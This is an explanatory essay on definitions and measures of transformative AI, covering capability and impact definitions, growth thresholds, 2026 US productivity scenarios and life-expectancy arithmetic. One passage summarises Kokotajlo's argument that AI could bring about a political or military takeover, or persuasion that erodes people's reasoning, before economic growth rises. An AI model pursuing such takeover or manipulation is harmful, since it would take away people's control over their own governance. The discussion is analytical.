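# What counts as transformative AI impact: capability, cost, generality and reliability

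## What "transformative" means when applied to AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. In the agricultural revolution, people who had lived by hunting and gathering settled down to farm. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the mid-eighteenth century, when machines and factories took over manufacturing, and population and living standards then rose as never before. This usual definition of TAI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, and many people who forecast AI progress or study AI policy have adopted the term.

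"Transformative" describes an AI system's effects on the world, whereas most other names for advanced AI describe capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the intellectual range of a person, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction and uses the term for effects on human well-being, whether these come through the economy, state power or international security.

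### Definitions by ability

A definition of AGI can be very detailed without mentioning the outside world. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, and test AI systems with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

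The score was not designed to show how far that gap limits GPT-5's potential effect on an economy. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their measurement does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. A system could score 100% and change very little because it cost too much to run or because the law kept it out of the jobs it could do.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind, places AGI at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It requires artificial superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually every task. The report's example of such a group is tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

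The bar for superintelligence excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Both are superhuman at what they do, but they are narrow systems, meaning they perform well in one domain or on one class of tasks. A general system performs well across most of the tasks people do. AlphaFold could, in principle, be transformative if its medical benefits were large enough, but it still wouldn't be a superintelligence.

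Not everyone keeps the distinction between AI's abilities and its effects. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, defines transformative AI as a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. The word "transformative" refers to an effect, but this definition describes an ability. Anyone who adopts it has already assumed that transformative AI must be general, at least as a suite.

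### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky arrived at the term by asking, as a funder, which developments in history were the most significant and whether anything his organisation might work on could compare with them. His short definition covers any AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". He called this rough and conceptual, and added a longer definition under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions.

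One condition covers AI systems able to perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that is ultimately widely credited as the main driver of such a transition. The systems need only be able to work without help. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working with them to make faster progress. He included the requirement to distinguish these systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

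Another of Karnofsky's conditions would be met by AI systems able to perform, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for more than half of all wages, at costs in the same range as employing people. He thought this would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also thought that AI with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some domains, and so would probably meet one of his other conditions.

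The remaining condition covers technology that consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, once it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition on the same scale. This differs from the research route, where the transition comes from something AI invents.

In the longer definition, which Karnofsky offered as the more specific one, only the jobs condition includes a price. It is also the only condition that an observer could check before anything had changed, by comparing a list of tasks and wages with what machines can do and what they cost. The research condition and the AI-centred technology condition both depend on what drove a historical transition, which people judge in hindsight.

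None of the conditions requires a system with every human ability. Karnofsky expected that a superintelligence, an AGI or "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, would meet the jobs condition. But he wanted a less restrictive word, because the impact might come from a few domains in which machines do better than people. He imagined systems that speed up science as a whole by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, and others that speed up a few very important fields but remain limited elsewhere. He was less sure about a leap in surveillance, and thought that whether it counted as transformative would depend on how it played out.

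Neither definition strictly implies the other, as Karnofsky said. If machines could do most of the work of 2016 at the same cost as human workers, but governments everywhere banned them from doing it, the jobs condition would hold and no transition would follow. Conversely, AI might satisfy the short definition but not the long one if it contributed a little to many advances that together remade civilisation, without being the main driver of any transition or inventing any technology that was.

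### How large the change must be

Comparisons with the industrial revolution are easy to misread. In his 2019 note *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment to show how much more the original industrial revolution changed them than other events in recorded history did.

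Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the same confusion by separating three levels of transformation. All three involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened. Their example is electricity, which society depends on so heavily that trying to abolish it now would very probably kill a catastrophic number of people, partly through the collapse of healthcare and trade.

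A change can be permanent without being important. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, has survived for well over a century because so many people and machines have adapted to it, but the world would be much the same with another arrangement of keys. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions, breadth, which is the number of aspects of life a change affects, and extremity, which is the size of the change compared with what came before.

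Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers fight and threaten one another, but their effects stayed mostly within a few domains. Electricity changed nearly everything people do. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses across the economy and many knock-on effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that electricity alone did not produce as extreme a break in measures such as health and economic output as the industrial revolution did. They base their levels of transformative AI on these comparisons.

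| Level | The change that the AI could bring | Historical comparison | AI that might bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces, automated decision-making |
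| Radically transformative | As broad as the level above, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that between them perform most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". Two people can therefore agree that AI will be "transformative" when one means a change like electricity and the other means a change like the end of hunting and gathering. Forecasters at Open Philanthropy and at the research group Epoch AI have used the stricter sense, and the unqualified term usually has that meaning. Other definitions are looser. Convergence Analysis, another research group, uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as benchmarks but defines transformative AI as AI that causes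 significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, a standard that electricity would arguably meet.

Some cases are hard to place in the three levels. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that breadth and extremity often go together, and for practical reasons they consider only examples with both. A treatment that added decades of healthy life would be an extreme change within medicine. It would also alter work, pensions and families, so whether it counts as narrow or broad depends on how many of its indirect effects one includes.

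A technology can also have broad impact without broad ability. Electricity is a general-purpose technology but has no intelligence. An AI system that could only design better batteries would be narrow, but its effects might still reach transport, power grids and warfare.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology produced change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam power is a candidate, but historians dispute how much it explains. Clusters of technologies, together with social conditions, seem to have produced the change. AI may fit this pattern better than it first appears, since it is more a method that yields many technologies, from language processing to robotics, than a single technology. Genewein and colleagues doubt that the change will come in one great step when human-level AI arrives, and find it more apt to think of a series of transformative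 changes across science and technology. If they are right, the requirement of a single "main driver" in Karnofsky's longer definition will be hard to apply even after the event.

### Potential and realised impact

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone included "potential" in the definition of every level because nobody can say for certain in advance what a given type of AI will lead to. Karnofsky's short definition uses the verb "precipitates", so it requires a transition that actually happens. His jobs condition requires only that machines be able to do the work at the stated cost. For that ability to lead to a transition, firms have to buy the system, workers have to reorganise around it, and governments have to allow it.

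Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed by 2036. Muehlhauser explains that this meant an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution might be more or less "locked in" by then, even if people had not yet felt it.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the path from capability to impact into three stages. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built the system. Later, it becomes part of widely used products and workflows. Last, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the human researchers directed, checked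 and revised it.

It is unclear how long the gaps between these stages will last. In American manufacturing, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ChatGPT figure counts early adopters, not gains in productivity. It shows that software can reach people very fast, but not how soon an economy produces more as a result. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the wait by helping to deploy itself, which would have no historical precedent.

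### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for something is one without which it cannot occur, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water, which is necessary for human life. Water is not sufficient, since oceans existed long before people did.

Under Karnofsky's longer definition, meeting any one of the conditions is enough for AI to count as transformative, so no single condition is necessary. The condition about jobs requires a cost in the human range, but the others don't mention cost. Showing that AI must be affordable to take over most jobs therefore doesn't show that transformative AI must be affordable.

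A single system that lacked some property but was still transformative would refute the claim that transformative AI needs that property. No AI has yet caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the proposed counterexamples are hypothetical, and some are much less detailed than others. Convergence Analysis argues that transformative AI need not be highly general, and gives the example of a narrow AI that might revolutionise energy production and so end scarcity and poverty. This is conceivable, but it is weak evidence until someone describes what the system would discover, who would build the power plants and why cheap energy would end poverty.

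Whether a system needs one property to be transformative can also depend on whether it has another. A transformative system could be unreliable or expensive, but perhaps not both. People can often make up for unreliability by running a system many times and keeping the answers that pass a check, but only if they can afford the runs and the checks.

With these cautions, the definitions leave three requirements to test: whether a transformative system must be cheap, reliable and general. Only one of Karnofsky's routes includes a price. He gives no success rate, although the word "unaided" nearly rules out a machine that needs a person to catch its mistakes. It is also unclear whether a system with a few abilities in the right few domains could be enough.

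## Measuring the change in economic output

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" can refer to how much richer people became, how fast they became richer, or how sharply growth sped up. AI would have to meet a different standard under each measure.

### Before and after 1800

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, chose his six measures by starting from the aspects of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him and looking for data going back to about 1000 BCE. He compared the changes before 1760 with those between 1800 and 2000. The measures are:

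- life expectancy at birth, for physical health
- gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population
- the share of people in extreme poverty, living on less than a dollar a day after adjusting for the cost of living
- the energy people capture each day as food, fuel and raw materials
- war-making capacity, as scored by the historian Ian Morris
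- the share of people living in a democracy

Muehlhauser used war-making capacity, which may seem an odd measure of well-being, to represent technology in general. He chose it because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods, and because armies have kept unusually good records. He found no long-run data on happiness or on the quality of people's relationships.

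All six measures turn sharply upward soon after 1800. Even the Black Death, which by his estimate killed nearly 10% of the world's population, has no comparable effect on the charts.

The income figures come from the economist Brad DeLong, whose series shows world GDP per person staying between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times to 1800, then reaching 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. (These are 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and over time.) From the top of the earlier range, income rose roughly 33-fold in two centuries, or about five doublings. Most of the rise came after 1900, with income growing nearly tenfold by 2000, compared with perhaps half between 1800 and 1850. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary by the economist Anton Korinek of his own research, puts the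 rise in living standards in advanced economies since the industrial revolution lower, at about twentyfold.

The early data are rough. Morris's scores for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser's source on democracy begins in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the upturn, but warned that this was quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. Even if he was wrong about the cause, the size of the change can still serve as a benchmark. But if historians can't settle the cause of that upturn after two centuries, economists may have similar trouble deciding whether AI caused the next one.

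The benchmark can be measured as a total, a rate or an acceleration. The total is a 33-fold rise in income, which means little without a time limit, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would achieve it in about 180 years. The rate is surprisingly low, at less than 2% a year over 200 years. The acceleration is very high, because growth after 1800 was some sixty times faster than before. That comparison assumes that income climbed steadily from 90 dollars in 1000 BCE to 200 dollars in 1800, or by about 0.03% a year.

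*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (not Korinek's summary of the same title), adds a time limit to Karnofsky's definition. It describes his transition as taking much less time than the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's short definition has no such condition, but any threshold stated as a growth rate implies one.

### Growth thresholds

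One threshold the draft mentions is growth in real (inflation-adjusted) output of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite an Open Philanthropy report on explosive economic growth for this threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, used a similar standard. She thought of transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever it would be profitable. Because of that assumption, her standard concerns the impact AI could have.

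Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since chosen a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when people find better ways to use the workers and machines they have, not simply when they add more. Because the minimum is given as a range, the definition has no exact boundary.

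*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts American TFP growth since the Second World War at about 1% a year, which would place the threshold at 3–5%. GDP would grow faster than that, because firms also invest in more capital and the workforce expands. In the paper's baseline without AI, TFP grows 1% a year and GDP grows 2%. If capital and the workforce responded in the same way to faster productivity growth, GDP would grow roughly 5–9% a year at the threshold.

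Doubling times show how far apart the thresholds are. A quantity growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. The rows below describe different quantities, so only their growth rates are comparable.

| Pace of growth | Rate per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 33-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World income per person, average for 1800–2000 | 1.8% | 40 years | 200 years |
| US GDP without AI | 2% | 35 years | about 180 years |
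| TFP at three times its average | 3% | 23 years | about 120 years |
| TFP at five times its average | 5% | 14 years | about 70 years |
| World output at the explosive-growth threshold | 30% | 2.6 years | 13 years |

If world output grew by 30% a year, it would multiply in 13 years by as much as average income did in the two centuries after 1800. Under the productivity threshold, GDP would take about 40 to 70 years to do the same, even with the extra growth from capital and labour, though that is still within many people's lifetimes. Both thresholds are smaller accelerations than the one after 1800, so someone who reads "comparable to the industrial revolution" as a statement about acceleration could consider even 30% growth too low a bar.

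### Changes that growth figures can miss

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasters rely too much on economic output. He is concerned with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some set of AI capabilities would bring this about after a delay, and another set, perhaps a different one, would speed up economic growth after its own delay. Using growth to date the point of no return assumes that the two sets of capabilities are closely related and that the two delays are similar. Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on those who make this assumption.

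He describes several ways power could shift first. Speeding up the world economy might require companies to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. A political or military takeover might need a narrower set of skills and less time, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that technically possible growth never happened. Or AI might become so persuasive that people could no longer reason well together about how to govern it.

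Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. DeLong's estimate that average income was only 300 dollars in 1850 fits this account. For the peoples Europeans had conquered, the decisive change came generations before world growth accelerated.

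A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that growth was already increasing by 1700 and that data for individual countries are more robust than world estimates. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, since growth will presumably accelerate there first, but thought most of his argument still held.

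Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Kokotajlo about the order of events. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives. Christiano has used output to define a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

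Kokotajlo's scenarios show that a decisive change could come before economic growth speeds up. They don't establish how likely this is, and he doesn't claim to have settled the question. They give more reason to doubt GDP as an early warning than as a record of whether AI eventually made people richer.

GDP can be slow to respond even when AI makes people richer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms adopting a new general-purpose technology first spend time and money on training, new software and redesigned processes. These investments produce little measurable output at first, so recorded productivity growth often slows before it rises. On this account, disappointing growth could mean either that a transformation is in its early stages or that none is coming.

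Cheap and free goods cause a different problem, because GDP values most goods and services at the prices people pay. Suppose an AI system gives people free medical advice as good as the advice they used to buy from a doctor. They are better off, but they spend less on consultations, and measured output may fall. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) summarises research by Coyle and Poquiz (2025), who argue that current GDP statistics systematically leave out such benefits, from free digital goods to better personalised services. The amount left out could be large if much of AI's value reaches people at home.

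Thresholds based on growth also exclude transformations for the worse. Muehlhauser used "transformative" for changes in either direction, including a catastrophe that returned human well-being to its pre-industrial level. He guessed, somewhat arbitrarily, that he would start to worry seriously about such a reversal if an event killed 15% of the world's population within three decades. An AI system that caused such a reversal would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but it would not meet a target for faster growth.

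### Why economists still use output

Much of the case for measuring output comes from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Statistical agencies publish GDP regularly, using methods they developed long before AI forecasts depended on the results. A company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can't easily make a whole economy look several times larger than it is.

Kokotajlo's own definition of a slow takeoff is much harder to apply. It depends on whether smaller AI failures gave people a chance to learn, how many projects had advanced AI, how worried people were about the risks, and how strange the world had become. He accepts that this definition lacks precise criteria, but would rather work on making it precise than use an exact measure of the wrong concept.

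Counting automated tasks is also difficult because the list of human tasks has changed as machines took over old ones and people moved on to other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800.

To account for bans and secrecy, Cotra defines transformative AI by the effect it would have if people used it wherever it was profitable. But no statistical agency can observe that hypothetical economy, so her definition loses the main advantage of using output, which is that it can be measured.

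Rapid growth is therefore better treated as evidence of transformation than as a requirement for it. If world output grew by 30% a year for several years, it would be very hard to deny that something transformative had happened, although economists would still have to show that AI was the cause. Ordinary growth is weaker evidence against a transformation, especially one that involves political power or free goods. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not expect any one indicator to provide a sharp boundary, and they propose tracking output alongside indicators such as wages, interest rates, the emergence of new industries and the share of income that goes to workers.

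### The American economy in 2026

American productivity has been growing faster than usual, but at well below three times its average rate. Brynjolfsson estimates that it rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to the technology news site The Decoder. His estimate combines strong GDP growth with a downward revision of about 403,000 to US job growth. The data are noisy, and some of the growth may come from spending on AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

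*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in private American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. He could win by a wide margin even if AI fell far short of his own definition of transformative.

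Adoption is still limited. Korinek and colleagues cite US Census Bureau survey data showing that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures overstate how much work involves AI, because firms that adopt it use it for only a few tasks and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of the economy's tasks, and that people used it in about a tenth of the cases where they could. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4% of all work, which is too small a share to affect national output much unless the gains on each task were enormous.

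The paper, published in September 2026 by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, sets out three scenarios for 2030. They differ in how many tasks AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity when they do, and how much it replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks and people use it in 20% of cases, so it reaches 4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, it affects 50% of tasks, people use it in 60% of cases, and productivity on that work slightly more than doubles. The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities.

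| US economy at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI reaches | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the previous year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total income from labour compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

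Only the extreme scenario passes the productivity threshold, with TFP growing at about seven times its usual rate. If that pace lasted, AI would be transformative under the definition that Korinek shares with Brynjolfsson and Agrawal. GDP growth would double the economy in roughly four and a half years, but it would still be only about half of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

No scenario reaches 30%, partly because of the model's design. It covers only AI's effects on cognitive work, excludes rapid advances in robotics, and leaves out some ways AI research could speed up further automation. Korinek and colleagues say it cannot produce the explosive growth found in some other models, so its results are little evidence that such growth is impossible.

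The extreme scenario also shows that the growth rate may be a poor measure of how most people fare. GDP is nearly a third higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost exactly the same. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Korinek's NBER summary describes more extreme scenarios, in which output grows more than tenfold while wages collapse.

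Most forecasters expect an outcome much closer to the modest scenario. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above official and private baselines.

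They also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while being as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists forecast that annual GDP growth in this scenario would be only 3.5% by 2050, enough to double the economy in about 20 years. Their forecasts could allow for regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI into existing work. If the economists are right, AI could come close to meeting Karnofsky's jobs condition and still miss both growth thresholds. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

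## Measuring the change in health and lifespan

After 1800, people became richer and began to live much longer. AI could lengthen lives again without making the economy grow much faster.

### Life expectancy, healthy years and maximum lifespan

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at death of a newborn if today's death rates at each age stayed fixed. Statisticians calculate it with a life table, in which they take an imaginary group of newborns and apply the death rate for each age in turn. If *μ*(*a*) is the chance that someone aged *a* dies within the year, the share of the group that survives past age *a* is

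*S*(*a*) = (1 − *μ*(0)) × (1 − *μ*(1)) × … × (1 − *μ*(*a*)).

Adding up these shares over all ages gives life expectancy. The calculation uses only today's death rates, so it doesn't predict how long today's babies will live. If medicine keeps improving, most of them will live longer than this figure.

Healthy life expectancy counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each year by 1 − *d*(*a*), where *d*(*a*) is the average level of disability at age *a*. A year lived with a disability of 0.2 counts as 0.8 of a healthy year. By the paper's figures, world life expectancy in 2023 was 73.2 years, of which 85.3%, or about 62 years, was healthy. The equivalent of about 11 years was lost to illness.

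Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached. The oldest verified person, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a paper on the ethics of longer life, describes a continuing dispute over whether this is close to a natural limit.

Each of these measures can change without the others. Suppose a third of babies die at birth and the rest live to 45 on average, which gives a life expectancy of 30. If doctors save all the babies, and those saved also live to 45 on average, life expectancy rises by 15 years although no adult lives longer than before. Blagosklonny (2021) points out in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that average life expectancy has been rising while maximum lifespan has not.

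Healthy life expectancy can rise with little change in life expectancy when medicine relieves conditions that disable many people but kill few. *Disease Prevention*, a Dutch study, estimates that eliminating mental and behavioural disorders would add only 0.3 years to men's life expectancy but cut their lifetime healthcare costs by nearly 15%. Life expectancy can also rise faster than healthy life expectancy when medicine keeps sick people alive for longer. The healthy share of life fell slightly between 1990 and 2023, from 86.2% to 85.3%, so people spent some of the years they gained in poor health. Maximum lifespan could rise without visibly affecting the world average, for example if a few hundred people reached 140.

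### The gain since 1800

Life expectancy is one of six measures Muehlhauser charted to show the size of the industrial revolution. He estimates that the world average was about 25 to 30 years before industrialization, having risen by perhaps five years over nearly three millennia. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. The rise began in Europe and reached China and India later. Today every country's life expectancy is at least as high as that of the leading countries in 1800.

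Life expectancy has continued to rise since 2000. Ashwin and colleagues report that the world average rose from 57.7 years in 1973 to 73.2 in 2023, or about three years per decade. The total gain from a starting point of 30 is now roughly 43 years.

If AI had to add another 36 years to count as comparable, world life expectancy would need to reach about 109. A proportional standard is much harder to meet, because life expectancy more than doubled between the pre-industrial era and 2000, and doubling it again from today's level would take it to 146.

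### Why curing one disease adds only a few years

Statisticians can estimate whether curing cancer would produce a gain on this scale by building a cause-elimination life table. They remove the deaths from cancer, leave all other death rates unchanged and recalculate life expectancy.

The US National Center for Health Statistics calculated how long Americans would live without each of 33 causes of death in *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013). At the death rates of those years, an American had a 22% chance of eventually dying of cancer and a 31% chance of dying of heart disease. Demo Memo's *What If We Eliminated Cancer?* (2013) gives the results in more detail. Eliminating cancer would add 3.2 years to the average life, and eliminating heart disease 3.7 years.

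The gain is so small because most people don't die of cancer, and those who do are usually old. Without cancer, the people who would have died of it would live another 14.6 years on average. But they make up only 22% of the population, so the average gain across everyone is 3.2 years. Heart disease kills more people, but they tend to be older and would gain only 11.8 years each, or about 3.7 years when averaged over everyone.

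Someone who survives one disease of old age is still at risk of the others. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives an even lower estimate of the gain in life expectancy from eliminating cardiovascular disease, 2.87 years, because survivors are likely to die of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's disease within a couple of years. The Dutch calculations give a somewhat higher figure for eliminating cancer, 4.1 years for men.

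These tables are calculated as if removing one cause of death left the others unchanged. That is reasonable for car accidents but not for diabetes, which also damages the heart and kidneys, so curing diabetes would probably save more years than a table shows. Even so, the tables would have to be off by a factor of 12 to turn three years into 36.

Eliminating a disease can raise life expectancy far more where it kills the young. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* covers a district where HIV and tuberculosis were at their worst in 2004–2007. Eliminating both at that time would have added 10 years to the life expectancy of 15-year-old boys and 14.7 years to that of girls the same age. By 2017–2018, after deaths from the two diseases had fallen, eliminating them would have added only about three years for either sex. A narrow medical advance could therefore raise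 life expectancy greatly in one place but only modestly change the world average.

### Why slowing ageing adds more

From early adulthood onwards, a person's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Actuaries call this the Gompertz law, and it is why even very good medicine extends life only a little. If doctors halved the death rate at every age, a 68-year-old would have the risk that a 60-year-old has now. People would live about eight years longer, but their risk would still double every eight years.

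Slowing ageing lengthens the time it takes for a person's yearly risk of death to double. A 25-year-old with a 0.07% risk of dying in the next year, typical of healthy young adults in rich countries, can expect to live about 49 more years if that risk doubles every eight years. The table compares what she would gain from different advances.

| Advance, from age 25 onwards | Years gained |
|---|---|
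| A cure for a disease that causes 22% of deaths at every age | 3 |
| Ageing slows by 10% | 4 |
| Death rates halve at every age | 8 |
| Ageing slows by 30% | 16 |
| Ageing slows by half | 34 |
| Ageing stops | more than 1,300 |

These figures are rough because real death rates don't follow the law exactly, but the result for the cure in the top row is close to the American tables' figure for cancer. Slowing ageing by only a tenth would have a slightly larger effect than that cure, and slowing it by half would nearly match the historical gain of 36 years.

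Slower ageing would delay the diseases of age without making people immune to them. *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of slower ageing, explains that laboratory animals whose ageing has slowed still die of the usual diseases of age, only later. At any given age their risk of cancer is lower, but their lifetime risk hardly changes.

Eliminating every disease of old age is therefore different from slowing ageing, and might achieve less. Ashwin and colleagues sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm. Their "ageing-related" group contains conditions whose burden rises steadily with age, such as heart disease, type 2 diabetes and dementia. Removing the entire group would add 17.4 years to world life expectancy, raising it to just over 90, compared with 3.3 years for removing all the diseases that mainly affect infants.

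A gain of 17.4 years would be less than half the historical gain. Ashwin and colleagues explain that older people would still die of other causes, including infections that do most of their damage in infancy. An infection that a young adult survives can kill a frail 95-year-old, even one without heart disease or dementia, because the rest of the body is still old.

Healthy life expectancy would rise by 20.4 years, more than life expectancy, so the average person would spend about three fewer years in poor health. Ashwin and colleagues chose complete elimination to show how the arithmetic works, and they call it extreme and unrealistic.

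No treatment is yet known to slow human ageing in this way. Blagosklonny says that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin postpone disease in animals and lengthen their maximum lifespan, but that medicine has not yet used such interventions in people. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* is sceptical of the main proposals, including "cellular reprogramming", which aims to turn adult cells back to a younger state. Its authors expect the body's complexity to make it very difficult to inhibit ageing without serious side effects.

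### Bostrom's 1,400 years

In the most extreme case, ageing stops altogether. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that medicine developed with superintelligent AI permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which he puts at about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk of death is constant, the expected number of remaining years is 1 divided by that risk, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

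Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average. About 93% of people would survive any given century, half would die within about 990 years, and some would live for several thousand. The average is also sensitive to the starting figure, which Bostrom gives as a range of 0.05% to 0.08%. It would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 years at 0.08%.

Bostrom uses this lifespan in a simplified model of whether people alive today would gain from the launch of superintelligence, not as a forecast. The model requires treatments that work completely and reach everyone, and a risk of death that stays level for more than a thousand years, despite any wars and disasters. Bostrom considers his assumption conservative because most deaths at age 20 have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might reduce those too.

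Bostrom compares 1,400 years with the 40 that the average person alive today has left. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. But very different prospects can have the same average. At that limit, a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of immediate death average about the same as a certain 40 years. Later versions of his model give less weight to distant years and to each further year of a long life.

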